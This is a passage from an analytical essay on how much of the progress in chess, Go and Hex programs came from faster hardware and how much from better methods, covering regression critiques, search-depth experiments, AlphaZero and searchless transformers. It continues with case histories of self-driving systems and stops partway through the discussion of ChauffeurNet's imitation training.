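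That condition may well not hold. Developers who write good programs can often get access to better computers, and Grace notes that Go programs on one popular server tended to use more impressive hardware for more important competitions. The slope would then be too steep, because part of the apparent effect of hardware would come from the developers' skill.

Thompson and colleagues also give two figures for the total growth of computing power in Go, a hundred-billion-fold and 390-million-fold, which differ by a factor of about 250. The data cover about 30 years. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly a doubling every year, computing power would take 29 years to grow 390-million-fold and 37 years to grow a hundred-billion-fold, so the smaller figure matches the yearly rate. A hundred-billion-fold increase over 30 years would be 0.37 orders of magnitude a year. At 246 points per order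 of magnitude, that gives 90 points a year, more than the programs' total yearly gain. The larger figure might compare the slowest machine in the data with the fastest, which would exaggerate the trend, but in that case it shouldn't be used in the growth accounting.

The paper's totals for chess don't agree either. It gives a hundred-million-fold increase in one place and a 140-fold increase in another. Growth of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year over 62 years comes to a factor of about 480 million, so only the first figure is roughly the right size.

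### Whether the slope measures a cause

Methods improved along with computing power, so a regression with computing power as its only input credits it with some of their effect.

A growth share near 100 percent is almost guaranteed when both series rise steadily. Suppose that computing power in chess had grown by exactly 0.14 orders of magnitude every year. The fitted slope would then have been the ratio of the two trends, 37.6 / 0.14, or about 269 points. Multiplying it by 0.14 again would give back all 37.6 points, whether faster machines had caused the whole gain, half of it or none. The number of articles ever published on chess programming would also "explain" the whole gain if it had grown at a steady exponential rate.

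The actual slope of 242 is 90 percent of 269, so the growth share of 90 percent mostly reflects how steadily computing power grew. The 88 percent of variation explained is weak evidence for the same reason. Departures from the trend, such as a program that ran on an unusually fast or slow machine for its date, could separate the two causes, because programmers working in the same year had access to much the same methods. The chess data allow few such comparisons, with 31 observations over 62 years. The Go data allow more because they average more than three observations a year.

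Thompson and colleagues reply to this objection by citing engineers' experiments, organisations' willingness to pay for faster machines, and statistical tests in an appendix.

Experiments provide convincing evidence that more computing power improves performance. Thompson told MIT News that before weather agencies spend tens of millions of dollars on a new machine, they run a forecasting model for twice as long and find that it improves. They then buy a computer fast enough to do the longer calculation in time. When the US weather agency NOAA installed a much bigger computer all at once, its forecasts improved sharply. Chess and Go programmers have run comparable tests by giving one program more time or faster hardware, and these leave no doubt that compute adds strength. But in chess, most of these tests show a gain of about 200 points or fewer per tenfold increase in compute, so they don't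 support the full 242 points.

Willingness to pay is weaker evidence. It shows that buyers expected some benefit, but not how many rating points they got per dollar or how the benefit compares with hiring another programmer. For chess it's weaker still, since IBM also stood to gain publicity from the match.

The appendix includes a test in first differences, which relates the change in rating between consecutive observations to the change in computing power. If two quantities drift upwards together at a steady rate, their changes will show no relation, because the constant term absorbs the drift. For Go, the slope falls only slightly, from 246 to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. For chess, it falls to 93 points and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and changes in computing power explain just 3 percent of the variation in rating changes.

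With these slopes, the growth accounting looks quite different:

| Points per tenfold increase | Points a year from compute | Share of yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, fitted to levels (242) | 34 | 90% |
| Chess, planning rule (200) | 28 | 74% |
| Chess, first differences (93) | 13 | 35% |
| Go, fitted to levels (246) | 74 | 88% |
| Go, first differences (209) | 63 | 75% |

The chess figure of 93 is probably too low. Ratings and machine speeds both contain errors, which are larger relative to a change between two observations than to a rise over six decades. Errors in the measured speeds pull the slope towards zero. A program may also take a few years to make full use of a new machine. Still, the test was meant to rule out that the chess result comes from two trends that happen to rise together, and it doesn't. The test supports the Go result much more strongly, although jumps in hardware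 and in method sometimes came together. As srconstantin points out, AlphaGo used much more hardware and more data than its predecessors, as well as deep learning, so first differences can't separate those causes.

Thompson himself says that as computing power for weather models grew a trillion-fold, users had to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more power, rather than just run old programs on faster computers. Much of their ingenuity went into this work. On this view, the slope of 242 combines the effect of faster machines with that of the methods people invented to exploit them, and no regression of this kind can separate the two. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the same dependence on scale for the largest gains in language models.

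This suggests using different slopes for different forecasts. The historical slope is reasonable for predicting how strong the best program will be in ten years, if people are expected to keep adapting their methods to bigger machines at the same rate as in the past. A forecast of how much a faster computer will improve an existing program should use a slope from tests of that program, which in chess will usually be lower than the historical one.

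### Why Grace found a larger role for methods

Grace estimates that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She calls the evidence on hardware very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that improvement. She uses the effect of hardware on a given program to estimate the likely contribution of faster hardware, subtracts this from the total improvement, and attributes the rest to software. This method avoids the problem of shared trends, but it depends on a reliable estimate of the effect of hardware.

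Grace quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. Dividing 60 by log₁₀2 gives 199 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as the Deep Blue team's estimate of 200. At the growth rate in Thompson's data, hardware would contribute about 28 points a year, or 56 percent of Grace's figure of 50.

The gap between 56 and 90 percent arises because Thompson's slope is 21 percent higher than the rule of thumb and Grace's figure for the total yearly gain is 33 percent higher than Thompson's. Together, these differences account for the gap, since 1.21 times 1.33 is 1.61, the ratio of 90 to 56. More than half of the apparent disagreement about hardware is therefore a disagreement about how fast chess programs improved.

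Neither total is clearly wrong. Grace's 50 points a year matches the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, on which ratings rose at that rate from 1985 to 2007. She also cites a 1994 calculation that put growth since 1960 at roughly 40 points a year, close to Thompson's 37.6. Elo ratings only measure strength relative to other players in the same pool, so it's hard to put people from the 1960s and computers from the 2000s on one scale. If the total is 40 points a year, 28 points from hardware would be 70 percent of it.

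The 2008 jump in the Swedish list's top rating also shows how easy it is to attribute a gain to the wrong cause. srconstantin credited hardware, and the association had doubled the processor speed of its test computers, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. But Grace found that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and that two other rating lists jumped around then without a change of hardware. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which is a better estimate of the new computers' effect. The rest of the jump seems to have come from the new program.

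The 120-point gain came with an eightfold increase in nominal computing power (twice the speed on four times the cores), which works out at 133 points per tenfold increase, even before allowing for the operating system. This is well below 200, partly because a chess program can't use four cores as efficiently as one core that is four times faster. Gains from hardware may also shrink at higher levels of play. Tests of the chess machine Belle in the 1970s found that each extra ply added about 200 points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that.

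Grace's most direct evidence of software's contribution compares programs on equal hardware. The best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of itself, and 256 points weaker than the best program of 2013 that used the same number of processors. The 256-point gain over seven years works out to about 37 points a year from software alone, as much as Thompson's figure for all causes combined. But nearly all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008, and Grace warns against projecting it onto earlier decades, when progress was smoother. For 2013 to 2021, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 percent of one leading program's progress to compute, also well below 90 percent.

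Grace criticises an older argument that had the same weakness as the regression. David Levy and Monty Newborn observed that between 1978 and 1989 the rating of the best programs rose 200 points with each extra ply that faster hardware made possible, and took this as support for the figure of 200 points per ply. Grace points out that this would mean better software contributed roughly nothing over those eleven years, which is implausible given how much it contributed later.

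In Go the disagreement has a different source. Grace reports that programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and that hardware could account for around half of this. Yet her figures for the effect of hardware are higher than Thompson's. Doubling the number of simulated games added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. That is about 330 points per tenfold increase, compared with 246 in Thompson's regression.

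The difference is in how fast computing power grew. Grace generally uses the rate of hardware improvement. If chips double in speed every two years, 100 points per doubling gives 50 points a year, or 60 percent of the 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured. But the machines in their data doubled in power about every year. At that rate, 100 points per doubling would give 100 points a year, more than the total gain, so the gain per doubling must have been lower for at least part of the period. Better chips would explain only about half of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale, so the rest must have come from developers using bigger machines. A forecast of Go ratings based on Moore's law would have missed that part of the growth, even with the right number of points per doubling.

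## Experiments with game programs: changing one input at a time

An experimenter can separate the effects of faster machines and better methods by playing two copies of one program against each other and letting one search further, or by running programs from different decades on the same machine.

### Search depth

Ken Thompson (not the Neil Thompson of the historical regression) ran the first such matches in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results. In 1982, Thompson took versions of Belle that searched 3 to 8 plies deep and matched those one ply apart. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. In 1983, he and Joe Condon ran a second experiment at 4 to 9 plies and found an average gain of 217 points. Other teams later repeated the test with their own programs and found average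 gains of about 195 to 232 points. Surprisingly, the gain hardly seemed to shrink as depth increased.

But Thompson's matches had only 20 games each. If a program scores a share w of the points over n games, the standard error of that share is about √(w(1 − w)/n). A score of 75 percent over 20 games therefore has a 95 percent confidence interval of 56 to 94 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 to 480 rating points. With that much uncertainty, a gain that halved between 4 and 9 plies could easily have gone unnoticed.

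Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games and ran the experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time.

| Depths (plies) | Games | Deeper version's score | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 30.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 40.4% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 45.3% | 118 |
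| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 48.5% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 51.3% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 52.4% | 84 |

The gain fell by half between 7 and 12 plies. Heinz could say with 95 percent confidence that the gains were smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8, but not how fast they declined. The deeper version lost about 11 percent of its games at most depths, but it won fewer and drew more as depth increased. One would expect this if both copies were making fewer losing mistakes.

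Deeper search still changed the program's preferred move about as often as before. In tests with another program, Crafty, each additional ply from 9 to 14 changed the preferred move in about 15 to 17 percent of positions. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, showed similar results down to 16 plies. So at these depths the new moves were presumably only slightly better than the ones they replaced.

Grace cites an estimate by Levy and Newborn that each extra ply takes about six times the speed. At that rate, Fritz's gains of 169 and 84 points per ply convert to about 217 and 108 points per tenfold increase in compute. Fritz skipped many unpromising lines, so each extra ply probably took less than six times the speed, which would make its gain per tenfold increase somewhat higher.

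If each extra ply added 84 points at Deep Blue's usual depth of about 12 plies, doubling its speed would have added about 33 points, compared with 60 under its team's planning rule. The two programs counted depth differently, so this only weakly suggests that faster chips contributed even less to the 1997 win than the rule implies.

Matches between copies of one program also seem to exaggerate differences in strength. One experiment in Heinz's list varied the number of processors instead of the depth and found a gain of 109 points per doubling of speed, nearly twice the usual rule of thumb. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the developers' own matches, but 379 points above it on a rating list with many different opponents. Dividing 109 by the ratio of those two gaps gives about 65, close to the rule of thumb. The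 agreement may be a coincidence, because the ratio comes from a much later program.

### Swapping hardware and software

A depth test can't measure better methods, because the program stays the same. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that compares an old program with a new one. The old program first runs on a typical machine of its time, and the tester measures how many times less compute the new program needs to equal it. The new program then runs on a typical machine of its own time, and the tester measures how many times more compute the old program needs to equal it. If programmers had only made programs more efficient by a fixed factor, both measurements would give that factor. If the second is much larger, part of the progress came from adapting programs to bigger computers.

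A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as hippke had already tried the first half in 2020. Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 without a neural network, reached Kasparov's level with the computing power of a 486-DX4, a 100 MHz home-computer chip from 1994. hippke limited the number of positions the program could search on a modern computer and used old benchmarks to work out which chip that corresponded to, rather than running it on a real 486. Thompson and colleagues also cite this result.

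Benchmarks on similar chips suggest that Stockfish would search a few thousand positions a second on a 486. Deep Blue searched more than ten thousand times faster, but Stockfish's better methods made up for the whole difference, so the supercomputer was necessary only with the methods of 1997.

In 2021 hippke ran the reverse test, with old programs on new machines. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home-computer processors became about 8 times faster over those eight years. Methods therefore contributed five doublings (2⁵ = 32) and hardware three (2³ = 8), so methods account for about 63 percent of the total. That is within the 50 to 70 percent hippke calculated from ratings.

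Over a longer period, the share of the improvement credited to each input depends on which one is changed first. Rebel 6, a commercial program of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, where it searched about 90,000 positions a move. hippke gave it 17.5 million positions a move, about 200 times as many, and played it against Stockfish 13 with the same allowance. In 1,911 games Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it about 941 points behind.

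| Program | 90,000 positions a move | 17.5 million positions a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 2900 (interpolated) | 3630 |

hippke moved the old program to the new machine first. Faster hardware then adds 274 of the 1,215 points between the top left and bottom right of the table, or 23 percent, and methods add the other 77 percent. But one could equally change the program first. hippke found that Stockfish needed only about 20,000 positions a move to equal Rebel at 16 million, so its rating there should be about 2689. Interpolating between 20,000 and 17.5 million gives the estimate of 2900 at 90,000 positions. On this path methods add about 485 points and hardware about 730, or 60 percent. The interpolation probably understates Stockfish's rating on the old machine, since gains are steeper at low compute, so the true share for hardware is likely a bit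 lower. The ratings also come from lists decades apart. Still, no experiment can give a single correct share here, because the new program benefits much more from the new hardware than the old program does.

The same data give a rough answer to Christiano's second question. Rebel gained about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, closing the remaining 941 points would take roughly 70 million times as much compute, and in practice more, since the gains keep shrinking. Better methods therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of 800 at Rebel's level of play and by a factor of at least tens of millions at Stockfish's. A statement like "algorithms improved a thousandfold" means little without the level of performance at which the improvement was measured.

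The gain from hardware varies just as much for a single program. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke put the gain per doubling of compute at about 300 points when a program has very little compute and about 30 after ten more doublings. The familiar figure of 60 to 70 points applies to the range in between, where programs usually run.

The tests also count some gains from compute as gains from methods. Christiano pointed out that some of the knowledge in modern programs came from playing or studying huge numbers of games on large computers, and he wanted to exclude that knowledge if a developer in the earlier period could not have afforded the computation. Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, so the 77 percent attributed to methods includes the benefit of training that network.

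### Learning in place of hand-tuning

Nobody had managed to write an evaluation function for Go that was good enough to support a strong search, so DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained one. For AlphaGo, it first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved the network by playing it against earlier versions of itself. It used games from this self-play to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017 and plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses no human games. Its single network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a value v for the position.

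AlphaZero chooses a move with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions unevenly and spends most of its effort on promising moves:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest score Q + c·p·√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value found so far after that move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.
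2. When it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it runs the network once to get p and v.
3. It adds v to the averages of all moves on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.
4. After several hundred repetitions, it plays the move with the most visits.

The search usually picks better moves than the network's first guess, so its choices can serve as training examples. For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the share of search visits that each move received (π) and, after the game ends, the result (z). Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p. The first term pulls the network's value estimate (v) towards the result, and the second pulls its move probabilities (p) towards the search's choices. The better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better examples. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*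 (Jones, 2021) describes this loop as amplification that leads from random weights to superhuman play without further human input.

DeepMind's 2018 AlphaZero paper in *Science* reports that 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generated the chess games for nine hours, while 16 newer chips trained the network. Each of the 5,000 chips could perform up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the chips ran at 30 to 50 percent of that peak, generating the games took about 4 to 7 × 10²¹ operations. Training the network took well under 1 percent as many. Go took more computation. OpenAI's comparison of AlphaGo Zero with AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

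In the same paper, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero needed more compute to play than Stockfish did, though people often infer the opposite from the thousandfold difference in positions. One pass through AlphaZero's network takes about 3 billion operations, whereas Stockfish, on 44 ordinary processor cores, could run only a few thousand steps per position. AlphaZero probably did about a thousand times as much arithmetic per second as Stockfish.

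The match is also a poor test of learning alone, because the two programs differed in evaluation, search and hardware. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) included a cleaner comparison in its tournament, keeping the trained networks and removing only the search. AlphaZero's network had a rating of 1992 when it only compared the positions after each legal move, and 2470 with 400 repetitions of the search. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, the ratings were 2418 and 2858. Search therefore added about 480 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela Chess Zero.

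Training can also replace a lot of run-time search. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* reports that KataGo, a modern Go program, plays at strong amateur level on a single processor core with one search repetition per move, and that older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter concludes that swap tests miss the main cause of progress, because the trained network depends on hardware that earlier developers did not have.

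The strongest chess programs have since combined the two traditions. Stockfish 17 still uses alpha-beta search but now evaluates positions with a neural network, while a distributed network of volunteers continues to train Leela using an approach like AlphaZero's, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes.

### The exchange rate between training and run-time compute

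Jones measured how playing strength depends on compute in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The board can be any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the network. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, each on a single graphics card, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. A program that plays perfectly exists for boards up to 9×9, which gave the ratings a fixed upper limit.

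On every board, strength stayed near the level of random play until training compute passed a threshold, then rose steadily, and levelled off at perfect play. In the steady part, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones compares this with a simple model in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two thirds of the time, roughly what he observed. (The model implies exactly 400 points per tenfold increase, so the fitted slope is somewhat steeper.)

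The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 118,000-fold (7⁶) from 3×3 to 9×9. Curves that Jones fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank as he included more sizes. This is the most encouraging result for forecasting in the game experiments, because he could predict performance on a harder problem before running the experiments on it. However, the method relies on knowing exactly how much harder the next problem is, and driving has no equivalent to a one-step increase in board size.

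Jones then varied only the search size of finished models, from 1 to 512 positions per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses these data, notes that the search during training stayed fixed at 64 positions, so the differences come entirely from run-time compute. With ten times the training compute, a model needed only about one-fifteenth of the run-time compute to play at the same strength, down to a search of a single position. At that rate, replacing a 512-position search with a single evaluation would take about 200 times as much training compute.

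Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how often the system will run. Suppose training uses T units of compute and each move uses r. Ten times as much training adds 9T and saves about 0.93r per move, so it reduces total compute after about 10 × T/r moves. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that will make billions of decisions, while a program that plays only one match should search more instead.

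Jones was surprised that training could replace search with so little compute, since search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). All three games are small and have simple rules, so the factor of 15 may not carry over to other problems.

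### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to play chess without any search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds assessing each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program gives a model the position with each legal move in turn and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

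The largest model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because only about 1 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, and nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before.

Against other programs on the same site, the model's rating was only 2299. Part of the gap may arise because people playing blitz have little time to find the model's mistakes, while other programs find them more reliably. In the tournament, the model was about 410 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. Larger models played better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points and doubling to 270 million added 40, with error margins of about 15 points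 on each rating. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that matching Stockfish may need a better network design or training method instead of more scale. The model's input also includes almost none of the game's history, so it can't tell by itself when a repeated position will lead to a draw.

The model plays without search but still needs a lot of computation to choose a move. It processes 79 symbols for each legal move and uses every weight once per symbol. With about 30 legal moves, choosing one takes 2 × 270 million × 79 × 30, or about 1.3 trillion operations. That is more than Stockfish could do on one processor core in the 1.5 seconds it needs to label all the moves in a position. Training took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, similar to AlphaZero's self-play. Every label came from Stockfish's search, so the network learned to approximate the results of search and did not find a way to play well independently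 of it.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how the network represents the relations between squares. Their models matched the earlier searchless players with 30 times less computation and were significantly stronger than AlphaZero with 8 times less. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* used the newer Stockfish 17 to label positions for another searchless model, designed to choose moves on any board, including boards unlike those in its training data.

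### Testing "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem, and by a wide margin. Built-in knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but progress then stalls, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the methods that scale with computation, and his main examples included chess and Go.

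AlphaZero is the strongest evidence for the claim, because one method learned three games from their rules and beat programs that specialists had refined for decades. The experiments with search depth and with Hex also support the premise that adding compute to search and learning keeps making programs stronger over a wide range, although the gains shrink near perfect play.

Deep Blue fits the claim less well, because its fast search relied on a largely hand-tuned evaluation function. The swap tests are a bigger problem for the claim. From 2013 to 2021, better methods contributed a factor of 32 in chess and faster processors a factor of 8, and many of the improvements in method were specific to chess. Monroe and Chalmers conclude that domain knowledge can largely replace scale. In the tournament paper by Ruoss and colleagues, the most general system was OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.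 It was also the weakest against other programs on Lichess, with a rating of 1755, while a specialised model with only 9 million parameters reached 2054.

Sutton could reply that his claim concerns decades, in which compute grows by many orders of magnitude, and that even Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with a trained one. That seems right, and hippke's results support it. In his comparison, Leela gained slightly more from extra compute than a conventional program did, and lost more when compute was scarce. So a specialised method that is better on a small machine can be worse on a large one. But a forecaster can't use Sutton's claim to date the crossover. Someone who accepted it in 1997 would have expected learning methods to win at Go eventually, but couldn't have derived 2016 from it.

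The game experiments also leave out the work of collecting data. AlphaZero generated 44 million chess games from the rules alone, so more compute meant more data. Every game also ended with an undisputed result. Self-play among simulated cars can replace recorded driving only to the extent that the simulated road users act like real ones.

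## Case histories of driving systems: what each was built from

Most self-driving cars of the 2000s and 2010s had a modular design, in which separate programs each did one step and passed the result to the next. Perception turned sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimated where those objects would be over the next few seconds. Planning chose a path and a speed, which a controller converted into steering and braking. For example, if a cyclist was approaching a parked van, perception would detect the cyclist 20 metres ahead, prediction would estimate a high chance that the cyclist would swerve around the van, and planning would slow the car.

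Engineers can test each module separately and write one by hand while training another. But a module can only use what the previous module passes on. If the format for describing a cyclist has no field for where the cyclist is looking, the planner can't take that into account, even when it is obvious in the camera image.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path. During training, backpropagation runs through the whole network, so errors in the final path change how even the earliest layers process the image. Engineers don't have to choose what information passes from one stage to the next, but they have a much harder time finding out why the car did something wrong.

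The table compares seven systems, drawing mostly on their developers' own papers and posts. Several of them used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| System | Computer | Data | Trained part | Hand-written part | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN, 1989 | One Sun workstation in a van | 1,200 simulated road images | Everything from image to steering direction | The generator of the training images | Follow a 400-metre path at 0.5 m/s |
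| Stanley, 2005 | Six Pentium M computers, three of them running the race software | Recordings of human driving; camera images during the race | Settings of the obstacle map; a model of road colour | Most of about 30 modules, including path planning | Finish a 132-mile desert course |
| Boss, 2007 | Ten dual-core processors | Road map drawn from aerial images | Little | Rules for tracking vehicles; three layers of planning | Drive 85 km on a mock city course in traffic |
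| PilotNet, 2016 | Nvidia Drive PX | Front-camera images paired with a driver's steering | Everything from image to steering | Scaling of the input image | Steer a car |
| ChauffeurNet, 2018 | One Nvidia P100 graphics processor | About 60 days of expert driving, plus synthetic mistakes | Planning | Road map and controller (perception was a separate system) | Drive a test car through turns and stop signs |
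| Tesla, 2024 | Tesla's own in-car computer | Video from customers' cars | Everything from camera images to driving commands | Little, by Tesla's account | Drive under a person's supervision |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Not given in Waymo's posts | Over 200 million driverless miles, human driving, simulation | Perception, prediction and planning, trained together | Limits that a separate safety layer enforces | Carry passengers without a driver |

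### ALVINN, Stanley and Boss

End-to-end driving is older than Deep Blue. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs for steering directions and one for the brightness of the road, giving about 36,600 weights in total. Training took 40 passes through 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. At about 6 operations per weight for each example, that is roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP, and AlexNet needed nearly 50 million times as much.

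The van followed a path through a wooded part of the campus in sunny weather, at less than walking pace. A conventional vision program at the same university drove the same course twice as fast on a more powerful computer, but Pomerleau noted that its developers had spent many months on algorithms and tuning, while his network took half an hour to train. The 1989 version only followed roads, and stopping for an obstacle was still a possible extension. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that the network could learn from a human driver in under five minutes and had driven on dirt roads and multi-lane roads.

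Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 desert race, had a modular design that included some learning. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. With a simple height threshold, the software marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as blocked. Sensors precise enough to avoid the problem would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team instead modelled how the error grew between laser scans. They tuned the model's settings on a small amount of recorded human driving, treating the ground the car drove over as drivable and strips on either side as blocked. The error rate fell to 0.002 percent.

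Stanley's other trained part helped set its speed. The lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought the car needed to reach 35 mph. So the software learned the colours of the road that the lasers had found to be clear, and looked for the same colours farther ahead in the camera image. It could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second. The team trusted this method only to decide when to slow down, and used the laser map for steering.

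Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won the 2007 mock city race, relied even less on learning. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a planner that generated a set of possible paths, scored each with an evaluation function, and chose the best one. The score depended on obstacles, curbs, speed, curvature and distance from the middle of the lane. This method is closer to Deep Blue than to a neural network, although Boss compared paths over a short distance and didn't search a deep tree of moves and replies.

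Boss classified anything that had moved recently and was in a lane or a parking lot as another vehicle. As a result, it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. In a qualifying run, its wheels raised a cloud of dust, which the software recorded as an obstacle, and the car sat turning its wheels back and forth for about a minute.

### How neural networks replaced the modules

AlexNet succeeded in 2012 at recognising objects in photographs, which was one of Boss's main weaknesses, so perception was the natural module to replace first. Perception also has fairly clear right answers, since people can label a pedestrian in an image much more easily than the best way to pass one. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's early cars used many specialised models, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that checked whether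 a light had turned green. The company gradually moved to a few large models.

The information passed between modules changed too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that programmers used to decide which facts to store about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Newer systems can represent an object as a list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, so the network keeps whatever helps it predict and plan.

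Nvidia's researchers skipped this gradual replacement. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues trained a network, later called PilotNet, to map images from one front camera directly to steering commands. The only training signal was the human driver's steering angle. They argued that this approach would eventually work better than separate modules because training would optimise every step for the final result, rather than for goals that people had picked, such as finding lane markings. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) notes that the network had no sharp boundary between the layers that analysed the image and those that steered.

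PilotNet had 250,000 parameters, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019), only seven times as many as ALVINN had 27 years earlier. The number of operations grew by more than the number of parameters, because PilotNet applied many of its weights at every position in the image. The task had hardly changed, since PilotNet produced only a steering command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the team's history of the project, lists whether an end-to-end approach could scale to a production car as a question that was open from the start.

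### What ChauffeurNet found about imitation

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) is the most informative of the seven cases because its developers changed the training method step by step and tested each version. They trained a network to replace the planning module in a Waymo car. A separate system handled perception and drew the scene from above, with lanes, traffic lights, the intended route, and boxes for other road users. The network used these pictures to produce a path for the next two seconds, which a controller turned into steering and braking.

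The training set consisted of about 26 million examples of expert driving (30 million in the abstract). They covered about 60 days of continuous driving at five examples a second, so neighbouring examples must have been almost identical. Pure imitation was enough for simple situations, such as stop signs, red lights and staying in a lane. But on a narrow street with a parked car, the network often got stuck behind the car or hit it.

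One reason was that the network could reproduce the recordings without learning what caused the driver's actions. If its input included the car's recent motion, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. This works on recordings, where the driver has always begun to brake, but when the network is driving, nobody has started braking, so it never stops. The team hid the past motion in half of the examples to force the network to rely on the sign.

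More generally, small errors take the car into situations that are missing from the recordings. Suppose a network makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions. If it recovers at once, it will make an average of 0.1 bad decisions in 100. If it hasn't learned to recover, and every decision after its first mistake is also bad, the average is roughly 0.001 × 100² / 2, or 5. Learning to recover therefore reduces bad decisions about 50-fold in this example. Achieving the same reduction through more accurate imitation alone would require a mistake rate about 50 times lower.

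More recordings of good drivers don't help a network much in learning to recover from mistakes, because good drivers rarely need to recover. Pomerleau wrote in 1989 that a network must also be shown how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. Bansal and colleagues created artificial examples of recovery by shifting the car's recorded position by up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to where the expert had ended up.

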